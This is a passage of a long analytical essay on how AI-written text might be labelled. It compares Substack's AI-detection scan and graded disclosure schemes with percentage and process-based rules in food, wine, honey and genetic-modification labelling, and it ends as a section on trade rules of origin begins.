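On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack gave readers an AI-text detector and let them choose their own threshold. Readers can scan a post, note, reply or comment, and Pangram estimates how much of it is human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, according to the newsletter Late to the Future. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that the scan works only on text of more than 100 words published after the announcement. Only the person who requests a scan sees the result, and Substack says the tools do not affect how people discover posts.

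One subscriber may not mind a score of 40% AI-generated while another cancels, but both still depend on where Pangram drew the boundaries between its categories. The version that Pangram (2025) introduced the previous December classifies text as fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, so Pangram had to decide how much AI help counts as light.

Substack writers can scan their drafts before publication and report results they think are wrong. They can also switch scanning off for a post, and readers then see "AI detection unavailable". At first writers had to run a scan before they could switch it off, but Substack dropped this requirement within days, after complaints. In late July they still could not switch it off for a whole publication. The newsletter writer haverin, in *This is the Line*, objected to having to repeat the procedure for every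 post.

Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement, which appears when someone scans their work. One writer said that English was not their first language and that AI shaped "the prose, never the substance". Another described speaking ideas aloud for 10 to 15 minutes, then drafting and revising with a model, and agreed that a scan calling the result AI-assisted would be accurate. Writers can use these statements to explain what they contributed, which a percentage cannot show, but readers have to take their word for it.

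Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, defended the scan in a post called "Against Claudefishing", after Anthropic's model Claude. Best objects to the mismatch when readers unknowingly give their attention to "something with no human thought on the other end", rather than to AI itself (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). Some readers welcomed the feature because they come to the site for human writing.

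Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old writer who uses AI, replied that a detector cannot show who had the original thought or lived through the events. This is a strong objection to using the score as a measure of human thought. Substack concedes that the tool cannot determine whether real care went into a piece, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. But an accurate score would still be useful to a reader who wants to know who chose the words.

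Other critics doubt the scores are accurate enough. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee warns that a single false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation, while Pangram's chief executive says its false positive rate is about one in 10,000. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the "How I make this" statements but thinks the scan starts from suspicion and discourages dialogue.

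Smiley, in *Why I won't be using Pangram AI scoring*, points out that every scan gives Pangram a copy of the writer's text, which the company could use to improve its models. Substack says that neither it nor Pangram uses publishers' content to train generative AI, but that assurance may not cover training a detector, which is not a generative model.

### Labels with several grades

Several proposals replace the single line with a scale. Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, suggests that websites send a short machine-readable note with each page, mainly for search engines, archives and other software. It is an individual's draft in the format used by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. The note would give one of four values:

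- **None:** AI played no part in creating the content or changing its substance.
- **AI-modified:** People wrote most of it, and AI helped with tasks such as grammar, style or a summary.
- **AI-originated:** AI produced the core of the first version, and people then reviewed it, edited it or guided it significantly.
- **Machine-generated:** AI produced most or all of it, with little or no human intervention.

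The third value suits Text B, the machine draft that a person checked and partly rewrote, better than any of the EU's icons. The note can also name whoever reviewed the text. But it applies to a whole page, so it could not mark the 50 machine-written words in Text C. It is also voluntary and easy to fake, and a page without one may still contain AI text.

A scale like this has three boundaries to dispute instead of one. The boundary between "AI-modified" and "AI-originated" is much like Amazon's and is just as hard to apply when a person and a model write alternate paragraphs. But mistakes may matter less, because a borderline text is placed one grade too high or too low instead of gaining or losing its only label.

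Malone's labels for authors show how hard it is to settle on the number of grades. Malone began with four, cut them to two ("AI-assisted" and "AI-generated"), and later added "Human Authored". A novelist who commented on the proposal wanted a separate "AI-collaborated" grade, so that people who use AI only for research and analysis would not share a label with people who let it write. Malone's "AI-assisted" label covers machine-written passages if the creator drives the work and makes the major decisions. Amazon's definition excludes such passages, so the same book could be "AI-assisted" under Malone's scheme but not under Amazon's.

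Xexéo goes further and gives each passage three grades. The first describes how much AI or anyone else altered an existing text, from no change to a complete restructuring. The second describes how the text was produced, from fully human writing to a multi-step machine process. The third describes how thoroughly anyone checked it. A machine-written paragraph that an expert has verified would score high on both generation and evaluation, which a single scale could not show.

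The scheme has five levels for alteration, six for generation and five for checking, which makes 150 combinations. Three optional scales cover why AI was used, who controlled it and what records survive. Adding them raises the total to 18,750. Xexéo acknowledges that so many decisions could tire authors and create false precision. An editor might find the detail useful in a dispute over a research paper, but few news readers would want to decode it.

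### The same memoir under two rules

The main private rules, with the EU's exception for comparison, fall into four groups.

| What the rule tests | Example | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first draft | Amazon KDP | Any text that a model created, however much a person edits it |
| How much machine wording remains | Authors Guild | More than a trifling amount |
| How much machine wording remains | Not By AI | More than 10% by the creator's estimate, with some uses exempt |
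| How much machine wording remains | Substack | No fixed line, since each reader judges the scan |
| What kind of task the model did | Springer Nature | Between copy editing and generative work |
| Who answers for the text | The EU's human review exception | Published text that nobody has reviewed and taken responsibility for |

The policies in the first two rows can lead to opposite results. An author might write a memoir and then have a model rewrite every sentence for clarity without adding anything. Amazon would apparently treat the book as AI-assisted and require no disclosure, because the author created the content and the model improved it. The Guild would refuse its mark, because the model rewrote full sentences.

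Now suppose a model drafts the memoir from recordings of the author's memories, and the author rewrites it by hand until none of the model's wording is left. Amazon would still class it as AI-generated. The memoir could well qualify as "Human Authored" under the Guild's definition, which covers only the text, though the Guild might object that the model had shaped the book. The author could then print "Human Authored" on the cover but would have to report the book to Amazon as AI-generated.

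## How do percentage rules for food and drink work?

The "Not By AI" badge asks for 90% human content but lets creators decide what to count and what total to measure it against. Food regulators have had to be more exact, because a company that chooses its own total can often get the percentage it wants. The American rule for organic food is a useful first example because it covers products that are only partly organic, like text that is only partly human-written.

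### The organic rule, step by step

"Organic" refers to how farmers and companies produce food. Independent certifiers determine which ingredients count as organic by checking whether farms and factories use approved methods. The company that labels the product then calculates what share of the recipe those ingredients make up.

eCFR's *Labels, Labeling, and Market Information*, from the US government's online collection of federal regulations, gives the formula. The company divides the weight of the organic ingredients by the weight of all the ingredients, leaving added water and salt out of both figures. If everything is liquid, it uses volume instead. It takes the weights "at formulation", when the ingredients go into the mix, and rounds the result down to a whole number, so 94.9% counts as 94%. A certifier verifies the calculation.

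The result determines what the company may print and whether it may use the US Department of Agriculture's "USDA Organic" seal.

| Organic share, without water and salt | What the front of the package may show | USDA seal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | "100 percent organic" | Allowed |
| 95% or more | "Organic" | Allowed |
| 70% to 94% | "Made with organic", followed by up to three ingredients or food groups | Not allowed |
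| Below 70% | Nothing about organic content, though the ingredient list may mark the organic ingredients | Not allowed |

*Labels, Labeling, and Market Information*, USDA's explanation of the original rule from December 2000, gives the general principle that the more organic a product is, the more prominently its maker may advertise the fact. The principle extends even to type size, so a "made with organic" statement can be at most half the size of the largest lettering on the same panel.

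The last 5% of an "organic" product can include non-organic ingredients only if nobody sells them in organic form and they comply with the government's National List of permitted substances. USDA mainly had minor ingredients in mind, such as spices, colourings and vitamins, which can be hard or impossible to find in organic form.

The rule combines a minimum organic share with limits on what the rest may contain. No ingredient may come from genetic engineering, irradiation or land treated with sewage sludge. A company also can't mix organic and non-organic versions of the same ingredient, such as by adding a little cheap flour to organic flour. A sauce that is 98% organic can't be labeled "organic" if it contains a preservative that is not on the National List, although it may still qualify as "made with organic tomatoes".

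### One soup, three results

Suppose a company makes a kilogram of soup from 300 g of organic tomatoes, 100 g of organic onions, 50 g of organic carrots, 50 g of ordinary pasta, 490 g of water and 10 g of salt. The organic ingredients weigh 450 g. Their share depends on whether the company counts the water and salt.

| Treatment of water and salt | Calculation | Organic share | Category by share alone |
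|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 450 ÷ 500 | 90% | "Made with organic vegetables" |
| Counted as nonorganic | 450 ÷ 1,000 | 45% | No organic claim on the front |
| Counted as organic | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95% | "Organic" |

It makes sense to leave water and salt out of the percentage, because nobody farms them. If water counted as nonorganic, a thick stew could carry a better label than a thin soup made from the same vegetables and pasta. If it counted as organic, companies could raise the percentage by diluting the product. Another 500 g of water would take this soup from 95% to 96%, though its nonorganic pasta would still keep it out of the "organic" category, because organic pasta is easy to buy.

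Companies also asked USDA to let them count dried ingredients at the weight they would have after adding water. USDA refused because this would make the organic share look larger than the ingredient's actual weight justified. It also rejected a trade group's request to calculate in tenths of a percent. The group had pointed out that a few tenths of a percent of added vitamin D would make a carton of milk look 1% nonorganic.

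A formula also has to specify when to weigh the food. The older version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Calculating the percentage of organically produced ingredients*, divided the weight of the organic ingredients in the mix by the weight of the finished product, again without water and salt. Food can change weight between those two stages. USDA found that certifiers interpreted the formula differently and so applied it inconsistently. Although food is easy to weigh, it took more than twenty years to settle the denominator, until a 2023 amendment based both weights on the mixing stage.

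### Where 95% and 70% came from

The organic categories go back to a 1990 law, the Organic Foods Production Act, which set the minimum for any organic claim on the front of a package at 50%. When USDA proposed its detailed rule in March 2000, it asked the public whether that was too low. According to USDA, every comment on the question recommended 70%, already the European Union's minimum. Commenters argued that American standards should match international ones and that organic ingredients had become easier to find. USDA agreed. These reasons concern trade and supply, not whether shoppers would see any difference between a product that is 65% organic and one that is 75%.

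The minor ingredients explain why the "organic" threshold is below 100%, but not why it is 95% rather than 92% or 97%.

The clearest compromise was over whether companies had to print the organic percentage on the package. USDA had proposed to require it. Many commenters wanted it on the front of anything less than 100% organic, so that shoppers could compare products. Companies objected that they print packaging in bulk before the harvest and can't be sure of the exact share. One industry association feared that consumers would not understand an organic claim next to a figure below 100%. USDA called the percentage "important product information" but made it optional. A shopper can therefore see "organic" on two jars without learning that one is 95% organic and the other 99%.

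Politics also affected what companies could put in the remaining 5%. In October 2005 a congressional subcommittee amended an agricultural spending bill so that it would change the 1990 law, including its rules on synthetic ingredients in organic processed food. According to New Hope Network's *Congress acts to amend organic foods law* (2008), the Organic Trade Association, an industry group, had proposed the wording, and people in the organic community disagreed about it. Changes like these can alter what "organic" means even if the 95% threshold stays the same.

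### Three minimums on one wine bottle

An American wine label can make several claims, each with its own minimum percentage. If a bottle is labelled "2024 Hudson River Region Merlot", at least 75% of the wine must come from Merlot grapes grown in that region, according to *Grape Variety Designations on American Wine Labels*, a guide from TTB, the federal agency that regulates alcohol labels. TTB's *Wine Labeling* requires at least 85% of the wine to come from grapes grown in the region, because Hudson River Region is an officially defined wine-growing area. eCFR's *Vintage wine* requires at least 95% to come from grapes harvested in 2024.

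These minimums don't directly set how much of the wine must meet all three claims, but together they imply a lower limit. If exactly 75% of the wine is Merlot from the region, and the 5% from another year is all part of that Merlot, only 70% of the wine matches the whole description. The minimums drop to 75% for the place and 85% for the year when the label names a country, state or county instead of a wine-growing area, so as little as 60% of a "2024 American Merlot" can match its full description.

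The wine rules also set a threshold for naming a single grape, and below it a winery that wants to name its grapes must disclose their percentages. A winery whose wine is 76% Merlot can call it "Merlot" without naming the other grapes. If the wine is 70% Merlot and 30% Cabernet Franc, the winery can't call it simply "Merlot", but it can name both grapes if it prints both percentages, each accurate to within two percentage points.

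TTB explains one of its numbers by taste. Wine labeled with a grape variety must ordinarily contain at least 75% of that variety, but the minimum is 51% for *Vitis labrusca*, a North American grape species, and for any other grape that officials find "too strongly flavored at 75 percent" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The labels of these wines must state that they contain at least 51% of the variety, unless they contain 75% or more. The regulators accepted that a smaller share of a strong ingredient can define the whole product. TTB gives no such reason for the ordinary 75% minimum.

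### Printing the share without a threshold

In the European Union, by contrast, makers of packaged food can name an ingredient without meeting a minimum share, but they must often print how much of it they used. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the principle of quantitative ingredients declaration* (2017) explains when they must print the amount.

Whether a company must state the percentage of an ingredient depends mainly on how the package presents the food. The company must state it if the ingredient appears in the product's name, such as the ham in a ham and mushroom pizza, or if shoppers usually associate the ingredient with that name, as they associate minced beef with chilli con carne. It must also do so if words or pictures on the package emphasise the ingredient, so a company that puts a drawing of a cow on the packet may have to state how much milk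 or butter the food contains. The rule also covers ingredients that distinguish a food from similar products, but the Commission and national experts had identified only two such foods, mayonnaise and marzipan.

The exceptions involve more judgement. Companies don't have to state the percentage of an ingredient they use in small quantities as a flavouring, such as the garlic in garlic bread. The regulation doesn't define "small", and the European Commission wants authorities to decide case by case. Another exception covers ingredients that appear in a product's name but whose exact quantity doesn't affect what people buy, such as the honey in honey beer.

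An ingredient's percentage is normally its share of the mix by weight, but if the food dries out, it is the ingredient's original weight divided by the weight of the finished food. In the Commission's example, butter cookies made from 200 g of ingredients, including 50 g of butter, weigh 170 g after baking. The label must show 50 ÷ 170, or 29.4% butter, although butter made up only 25% of the mix. Because meat loses water as it dries, a producer may use 120 g of pork for every 100 g of finished salami, which gives 120%. That would look absurd on a label, so the producer must instead write that 100 g of salami took 120 g of pork.

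Water counts in this system. If the company sold its soup in Europe as "vegetable soup", the label would state 45% vegetables, because 450 g of vegetables went into a kilogram of soup. If 100 g of water boiled away during cooking, the figure would rise to 50%. The American calculation would still give 90% organic for the same 450 g of vegetables, and both labels would be accurate.

The printed figure is an average that allows for normal variation in production. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) tells companies to round it to the nearest whole number, or to the nearest 0.5% if it is below 5%. The American practice of always rounding down is stricter. The looser rule is acceptable here because it makes little difference whether a label shows 44% or 45% vegetables, whereas a soup that drops from 95% to 94% organic loses its seal.

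### Honey from several countries

European honey packers used to be able to label honey from several countries as a "blend of EU and non-EU honeys" instead of naming the countries. They could use the same phrase whether 99% of the honey in a jar was Spanish or only 1%.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024) replaced such phrases with a list. Packers must now name each country where the honey was harvested, with its percentage, in descending order of weight. A front label might read "Spain 45%, Ukraine 30%, Argentina 25%". The rules took effect on 14 June 2026, according to FSAI's *New EU labelling rules for honey* (2026).

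According to the directive, the change was needed mainly because consumers care about where honey comes from and because countries had applied the old rules differently, which may have misled shoppers and made trade within the EU harder. Governments that want shorter labels may still let packers give percentages for only the four largest sources if a blend comes from more than four countries and those four supply more than half of it. The packer must still name the others in order. The only reason the EU gives for this option is a need for "a certain degree of flexibility", which suggests a compromise between full information and the practical problems of packers who buy from many places.

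Each country's share has a tolerance of 5%, calculated from the packer's own purchase and supply records. The directive doesn't specify whether this means 5% of the stated share or five percentage points. For honey labelled 40% Ukrainian, the first reading would allow 38% to 42% and the second 35% to 45%. The difference matters more for small shares, since under the second reading a packer could state 4% for a country that supplied almost nothing.

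### What every percentage rule has to decide

The four regimes answer the same basic questions in different ways. The wine column covers only grape varieties.

| Design choice | Organic food (US) | Grape variety (US) | Ingredients (EU) | Honey origin (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weight, or volume for liquids | Share of the wine | Weight | Weight |
| Denominator | All ingredients except added water and salt | All the wine | All ingredients, or the finished food if it dries out | All the honey |
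| Thresholds | 70%, 95% and 100% | 75%, or 51% for some grapes | None | None |
| Tolerance | None, and shares round down | Two points either way if the label names several grapes | Normal variation in production | 5% for each country |
| Duty or privilege | Privilege | Privilege | Duty | Duty |

For text, the obvious unit is the word, but a rule could also count sentences or claims. Deciding which words belong in the total raises the same problem as the water in the soup. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 words in Text C, the opinion piece with 50 machine-written words, are quotations from council minutes, which neither the writer nor the model composed. If the rule excludes them, the machine share rises from 5% to just over 8%. If the rule counts them as human, a writer can lower the machine share by pasting in more quotations, just as a company could raise its organic share by adding water. A text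 rule would need its own list of exclusions, probably including quotations, standard legal wording and reference lists.

With more thresholds, a small error usually matters less. A soup that falls just short of 95% organic can still be labeled "made with organic vegetables", whereas a single threshold either grants a borderline product the full label or denies it any. But each extra category gives readers another term to learn. The European ingredient rule avoids thresholds by requiring labels to state the share, so the shopper rather than the regulator decides how much is too much. Substack's scan does something similar for text.

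Who benefits from uncertainty depends on whether a label is required or voluntary. Organic labels are voluntary, and USDA assumes that companies use them because they help sell the product. A company that can't prove its product's organic share can't use the label, so it has a good reason to keep records. Similarly, a company that bottles another winery's wine may print the vintage year only if it has the producer's records. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark is also voluntary, although the Guild accepts a signed promise as proof.

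Under a compulsory AI label, by contrast, writers who expect the label to put readers off gain from having no records, because the authorities then have to show that the machine share was too high. Honey packers also face a compulsory label, but they can't avoid it by saying nothing, because every jar must state an origin. A rule for text could likewise require every article to state its machine share, even if the share is zero. That would put a notice on many texts that no model touched.

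### What the comparison keeps and loses

The organic rule limits what may go into the remaining 5%, and this feature carries over particularly well to text. A pure percentage rule would probably exempt Text C, even though the model supplied its central claim. A newspaper could instead let models write up to 5% of an article but ban them from supplying quotations, statistics or the main argument. Text C would then fail despite its low machine share. The 51% rule for strong-tasting grapes also reflects the fact that an ingredient's effect can be out of proportion to its quantity. Judging importance is harder for text, because officials can assess a grape variety once and apply the result to every bottle, but someone would have to assess each machine-written passage separately.

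Another approach, based on the European ingredient rule, would make the duty to disclose depend on what the publisher emphasises. A columnist's name and photograph above an article promote it as that person's work, much as a drawing of a cow on a packet of biscuits promotes the butter in them. A publisher that promotes a column this way could be required to say how much of it the columnist wrote. An unsigned notice about roadworks could go without a label because it isn't promoted as any particular person's work.

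The comparison works less well when a person gives a model a short text to expand. In Text B, a model turned 150 words of notes into an article. The notes are a little like a dried ingredient, which regulators count in different ways. USDA counts a powdered spice at its dry weight, while the European Commission lets companies count an ingredient they reconstitute during manufacture at its weight before drying. The writer of the notes might likewise get credit for 150 words or for everything in the article that came from them. But a factory knows how much water it added, and it is much harder to tell which parts of an expanded article came from the notes and which the model made up.

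The biggest difference between food and text is that an edit removes the words it replaces. In Text A, the model's 300 replacement words make up 30% of the finished text, but only about 23% of the 1,300 words that the person and the model wrote in total. Salami also weighs less than the ingredients that went into it, but it loses only water, while Text A lost some of the person's own words. A soup company can weigh its tomatoes before blending them, and its recipe and invoices still show 300 g afterwards. If the writer of Text A didn't save the original draft, nobody can calculate either percentage with confidence.

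## Should a label follow how a thing was made or what can be detected in it?

If the writer of Text A threw away the original draft, an official checking how much the model changed can either look for other records of the work or test the finished article. The first approach suits a *process-based label*, which depends on how people made a product, even if nothing in the product shows it. Amazon's ebook rule is process-based, because a model's first draft counts even if a person later replaces every word. The second approach suits a *detection-based label*, which depends on what a test can find in the product. An example is Substack's scan, which checks only the published wording.

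Food laws differ on this question for genetically modified crops. Oil from modified soybeans can be refined until no laboratory can find modified DNA in it. The European Union still requires a label on that oil, but the United States, for now, does not.

### How the EU labels what it can't test

The EU's 2003 rules require a label on food that contains genetically modified organisms and on food made from them, such as refined oil, starch and syrup. Food made from them needs the label even if tests can't detect any modified DNA or protein in it.

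Testing the oil would be pointless, so the system relies on written records. Whoever sells genetically modified soybeans must tell the buyer so in writing. The mill passes the information to the bottler, the bottler to the shop, and each business keeps a record of the sale for five years. An inspector who doubts an unlabelled bottle can follow the records back to the beans, which still contain enough DNA to test.

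A food needs no label if genetically modified material makes up at most 0.9% of an ingredient and got there by accident or in a way that was technically unavoidable. The company must be able to show that it took suitable steps to keep the material out. The percentage is calculated separately for each ingredient, so a company can't lower it by adding other ingredients to the food. If soy flour makes up 2% of a biscuit and a fifth of that flour is modified, the biscuit needs a label because 20% of the ingredient is modified, even though the modified flour is only 0.4% of the biscuit.

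Even this system stops following the process at some point. Milk from a cow that ate modified maize needs no label.

### The American exemption for refined food

Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016, after Vermont and other states began passing their own. It covers food that "contains" genetic material modified with certain laboratory techniques, unless the change occurs in nature or conventional breeding could have produced it. The official term for such food is "bioengineered".

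USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service set out the details in its *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018). The standard allows up to 5% bioengineered material in each ingredient if it is inadvertent or technically unavoidable. It also exempted food in which the modified material is undetectable. To use this exemption, a company could keep records showing that its refining process makes the material undetectable, instead of testing every batch. The exemption matters a great deal because highly processed products such as sodas and cooking oils account for about 70% of all genetically modified food ingredients, according to DTN's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* (2026).

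In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the plaintiffs, the grocery chain Natural Grocers and several campaign groups, about the exemption. The judges reasoned that, in ordinary English, a food contains whatever is inside it, whether or not a particular method can find it. USDA argued that the law doesn't require certainty, and that a company does enough to establish that a food doesn't contain the material by showing that nobody can detect it.

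The judges used USDA's own rule against this argument. In the rule, USDA acknowledged that an insensitive test can miss modified DNA, but it never defined how sensitive a test had to be. USDA had also accepted that a better test could one day mean that an exempt food needed a label, even though the food had not changed. And since a company had to validate its refining process only once, it could keep the exemption even after newer tests could find modified DNA in its oil.

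However, the court rejected the European position by refusing the plaintiffs' request for a label on every refined food made from bioengineered crops. The 2016 law requires USDA to decide what amount of a bioengineered substance makes a food bioengineered, so USDA could lawfully set that amount at the limit of a chosen test. But USDA had not relied on this power when it created the exemption, and courts may uphold an agency's choice only for the reasons the agency gave. Under the ruling, labeling therefore depends on what is in the food. An oil with truly no modified DNA left would fall outside the American definition, even though it would need a label in the EU.

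In August 2026 a district court cancelled the exemption, effective 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). USDA had planned to propose a new rule that month, but by 26 August it had not sent one to the White House budget office for review. According to another law firm, Wiley, in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline*, USDA had earlier told the court that it expected to finish the rule by the end of 2026. If USDA has no new rule in place by 2028, the statute's definition will apply without any detection threshold. The case did not involve the 5% allowance for accidents, which stays.

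| Food | EU | US until the end of 2027 | US from 2028 without a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour from modified soybeans | Label | Label | Label |
| Refined oil from modified soybeans, with no detectable modified DNA | Label | No label | Label if any modified DNA remains |
| Maize flour that is 3% modified by accident | Label | No label | No label |
| Milk from cows fed modified maize | No label | No label | No label |

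### A rule that counts edits

The EU has since moved away from labelling some gene-edited plants by how they were made. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose DNA scientists changed at chosen places, often with the editing tool CRISPR, and plants given genes that breeders could have introduced by crossing. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with stay under the existing rules. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will not apply until 17 July 2028.

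The regulation creates two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. EU law will treat these as conventional plants, and food made from them will need no genetic-modification label. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which will still be subject to the full labelling requirements.

A plant qualifies for category 1 only if it stays within limits on the size of certain changes, the number of changes in any one protein-coding sequence (roughly, a gene) and the total number of changes. The total allowed rises with the number of genome copies in the plant's cells. Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of modified crops, reports that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted a cap of 20 changes per copy. That would allow 40 changes in barley, which has two copies, and 120 in wheat, which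 has six. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* gives the agreed figure as fewer than 20.

A percentage would be useless here because the wheat genome has roughly 16 billion chemical letters. 120 single-letter edits would round to zero, although even one could disable a gene. The regulation also excludes plants from category 1 if breeders edited them to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, regardless of the number of edits.

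Defenders of the criteria argue that such changes already occur in nature. The regulation cites scientific evidence that targeted editing can produce alterations similar to those from natural mutation and conventional breeding. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, add that the new tools are more precise than older ones. The European Food Safety Authority took a similar view in 2024, after France's food safety agency questioned the scientific basis for the proposed limits.

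Critics reply that similar-looking changes may have different effects. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, call the criteria "exceptionally loose", partly because they allow deletions of any size. Robinson, who directs a campaign group, and Antoniou, a molecular geneticist, want developers to sequence each plant's whole genome and compare its proteins and other chemistry with those of its unedited parent, since editing can also cause unintended changes. Their objection would still apply if the cap were 10 instead of 20, because a count doesn't show what the edits do to the plant. The defenders' evidence supports treating lightly edited plants like conventional ones, but it doesn't show that the resemblance ends at 20.

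Counting edits would suit text only in some cases. It requires an original to compare with, such as a plant's parent. Text A has one if the writer saved the draft, but Text B has only the notes. Swapping 300 separate words in Text A would count as 300 edits, while the 50-word block the model inserted in Text C would count as one. A cap on edits would therefore restrict the polished article most and could miss the inserted argument, unless it also limited the size of each edit or, like the plant rule, excluded certain kinds of change altogether.

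The plant regulation's basic test, whether a breeder could have produced the same plant, doesn't work for text. It separates some plants from others because conventional breeding can't, for example, move a bacterial gene into maize. But a person could have written any sentence that a model writes, so the same test would exempt every text.

### What buyers want and what inspectors can prove

Supporters of process-based labels think people are entitled to care about things that leave no trace in the product. An egg from a free-range hen may be chemically identical to one from a caged hen, but many shoppers still want to know which they are buying. Natural Grocers told the Ninth Circuit that its 162 stores try to avoid genetically engineered products, including refined ones, because of its founding principles and its customers' wishes. Without a label, it has to pay for its own investigations.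 When producers have no duty to disclose how a food was made, every buyer who cares has to find out separately.

Supporters of the other approach think a rule should be based on the thing itself. According to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), the seed companies Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva have long argued that regulators should assess a plant's genetic characteristics, not the technique behind them. The companies have a commercial interest in this, but there is also a practical argument for it, because European laboratories have found that no test can tell a gene-edited plant from an ordinarily bred one with identical DNA. If nobody can check whether companies follow a labelling rule, honest ones pay for separate storage and records while competitors who lie save the money.

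The EU has not settled on one answer. Its new regulation requires seed bags and a public database to identify category 1 varieties, so that farmers and food companies can avoid them, and it bars organic producers from using them. Shoppers who object to gene editing can therefore buy organic food, but an ordinary supermarket loaf carries no notice. Amazon's rule for ebooks has a similar effect.

For refined oil, I expect the paper trail to overcome much of the enforcement objection, because separate businesses hold matching records and an inspector can still test the beans.

 

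Text has neither safeguard, because the writer is often the only person who saw how it was made, and the machine's words look no different from the writer's at any earlier stage. A chatbot company may have a log of the session, but the log isn't part of any chain of sale.

A detection-based rule for text would have the same problem the Ninth Circuit found in USDA's exemption. An essay that needed no label in March might need one in June only because a company had updated its detector. An article written entirely by a model would count as human-written if the detector missed it.

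### Accidents and deliberate use

The EU's 0.9% and the American 5% thresholds both cover genetically modified material that gets into food by accident, as when pollen blows in from a neighbour's field or a mill grinds ordinary maize on equipment that still holds traces of a modified batch. When the Agricultural Marketing Service wrote the American rule, it rejected a proposal to allow a similar 5% for bioengineered substances that a company adds on purpose.

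Under EU rules, two sacks of maize flour that are each 0.7% genetically modified can be treated differently. A sack needs a label if the miller mixed in the modified maize to save money, but not if the maize came from a badly cleaned truck. A laboratory would get the same result from both. The allowance for accidents therefore depends on how the modified maize got into the flour, and a company needs records to use it.

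The distinction makes sense because allowances for accidents and for deliberate use affect behaviour differently. With no allowance for accidents, a careful farmer could be liable for a neighbour's pollen, and many would give up keeping crops separate. An allowance for deliberate use would let companies add the cheaper ingredient up to the limit without saying so. There can be good reasons for such an allowance, as with the minor non-organic ingredients in "organic" food, but USDA restricts which ingredients can make up that 5%.

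Machine text rarely gets into an article by accident, since somebody usually has to ask a model for it. The closest case is probably a phone or word processor that changes a word without the writer noticing. Autocomplete is different, because the writer sees the suggestion and accepts it. If a rule ignores a few accepted words, it should do so because they are too few to matter, not because they are accidental. Otherwise the exemption could also cover a whole page of accepted suggestions.

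Quotations are harder because a reporter who quotes a company's press release may have no idea that a model wrote it. The reporter chose the words without choosing to use machine text, and could hardly ask every source how a statement was written. A rule could leave attributed quotations out of the count, since the reader can already see that the words are not the reporter's. That exemption would not cover a newspaper that pastes the press release into its own story without quotation marks.

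The most important case is a contributor who uses a model and doesn't mention it. Suppose a newspaper commissions an article from a freelancer, who promises to write it personally but has a model write half. The freelancer used machine text deliberately, but the newspaper would be publishing it by accident. *Shy Girl* would be a similar case if, as Mia Ballard says, an editor was responsible for the suspect passages.

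A small percentage allowance would not help a newspaper much, because undisclosed machine text tends to come in paragraphs rather than traces. The EU's requirement that food companies take suitable steps is a better model. A newspaper that asks contributors about AI, writes their answers into the contract and follows up on doubts could avoid a penalty if a contributor's answer proves false. It should still have to add the label once it learns the truth, because readers have the same interest in knowing, whoever was at fault.

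### When only the idea came from the model

Suppose a columnist writing against a library's closure asks a model for arguments. The model suggests that closing the library would save no money, because the council would still owe rent on the building for nine years. The columnist checks the lease and makes the argument without using any of the model's wording.

Under a detection-based rule, the column needs no label, however good detectors become. Refined oil might still come to need one, because a better test could detect a trace of DNA in it.

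A rule based on how a text was made could cover the column, but it would have to specify how many earlier steps count. In food law, the EU requires a label on oil made from genetically modified soybeans, however refined the oil is, but not on milk from a cow that ate genetically modified maize. American law also rules out treating animal products as bioengineered solely because of the animal's feed. A columnist who only paraphrases the model's argument is doing something like refining the oil, while one who tests the argument, drops the weak half and connects it to the town's own records is arguably doing something more like digesting the feed.

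Most cases would fall between these, and an outsider could rarely tell which one a column was closer to. Anyone proposing a rule that covered every borrowed idea would also have to explain why a suggestion from a model needs a label when one from a friend or a search engine doesn't. The source of the idea hardly matters to a reader who mainly wants to know whether the claim about the rent is true, once the columnist has read the lease.

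How a text was made matters more where people are judging the writer's own thinking, as in an exam or a literary prize. A teacher can ask a student to explain how an argument developed, and the Caine Prize investigators could interview people and read drafts. A process-based rule about ideas is at least workable in these cases, because the writer has agreed to answer questions. The Authors Guild is in a more typical position, because it can rely only on an author's signed promise.

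## How do trade rules decide where a product was made?

A columnist who takes an argument from a model, tests it and rebuilds it from the town's records has arguably made something new. Customs officials have judged similar claims about physical goods for more than a century. When a factory in one country finishes a product begun in another, they have to decide whether the finishing work was enough to change the product's country of origin.

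The Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin* describes two kinds of origin rules. Preferential rules determine which goods get the lower duties in a trade agreement, while non-preferential rules cover everything else, such as ordinary tariffs and labels. In 2018 the United States put an extra 25% tariff on certain Chinese goods, so a company that ships Chinese parts to the Philippines for assembly has a strong reason to argue that the finished product is Philippine.

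US law generally requires foreign goods to carry the name of their country of origin. If a product was made in several countries, the main US test assigns its origin to the last one in which it went through a *substantial transformation*. This means that work done there turned the materials into a new article with a different name, character or use.

### Corks, shoes and flashlights

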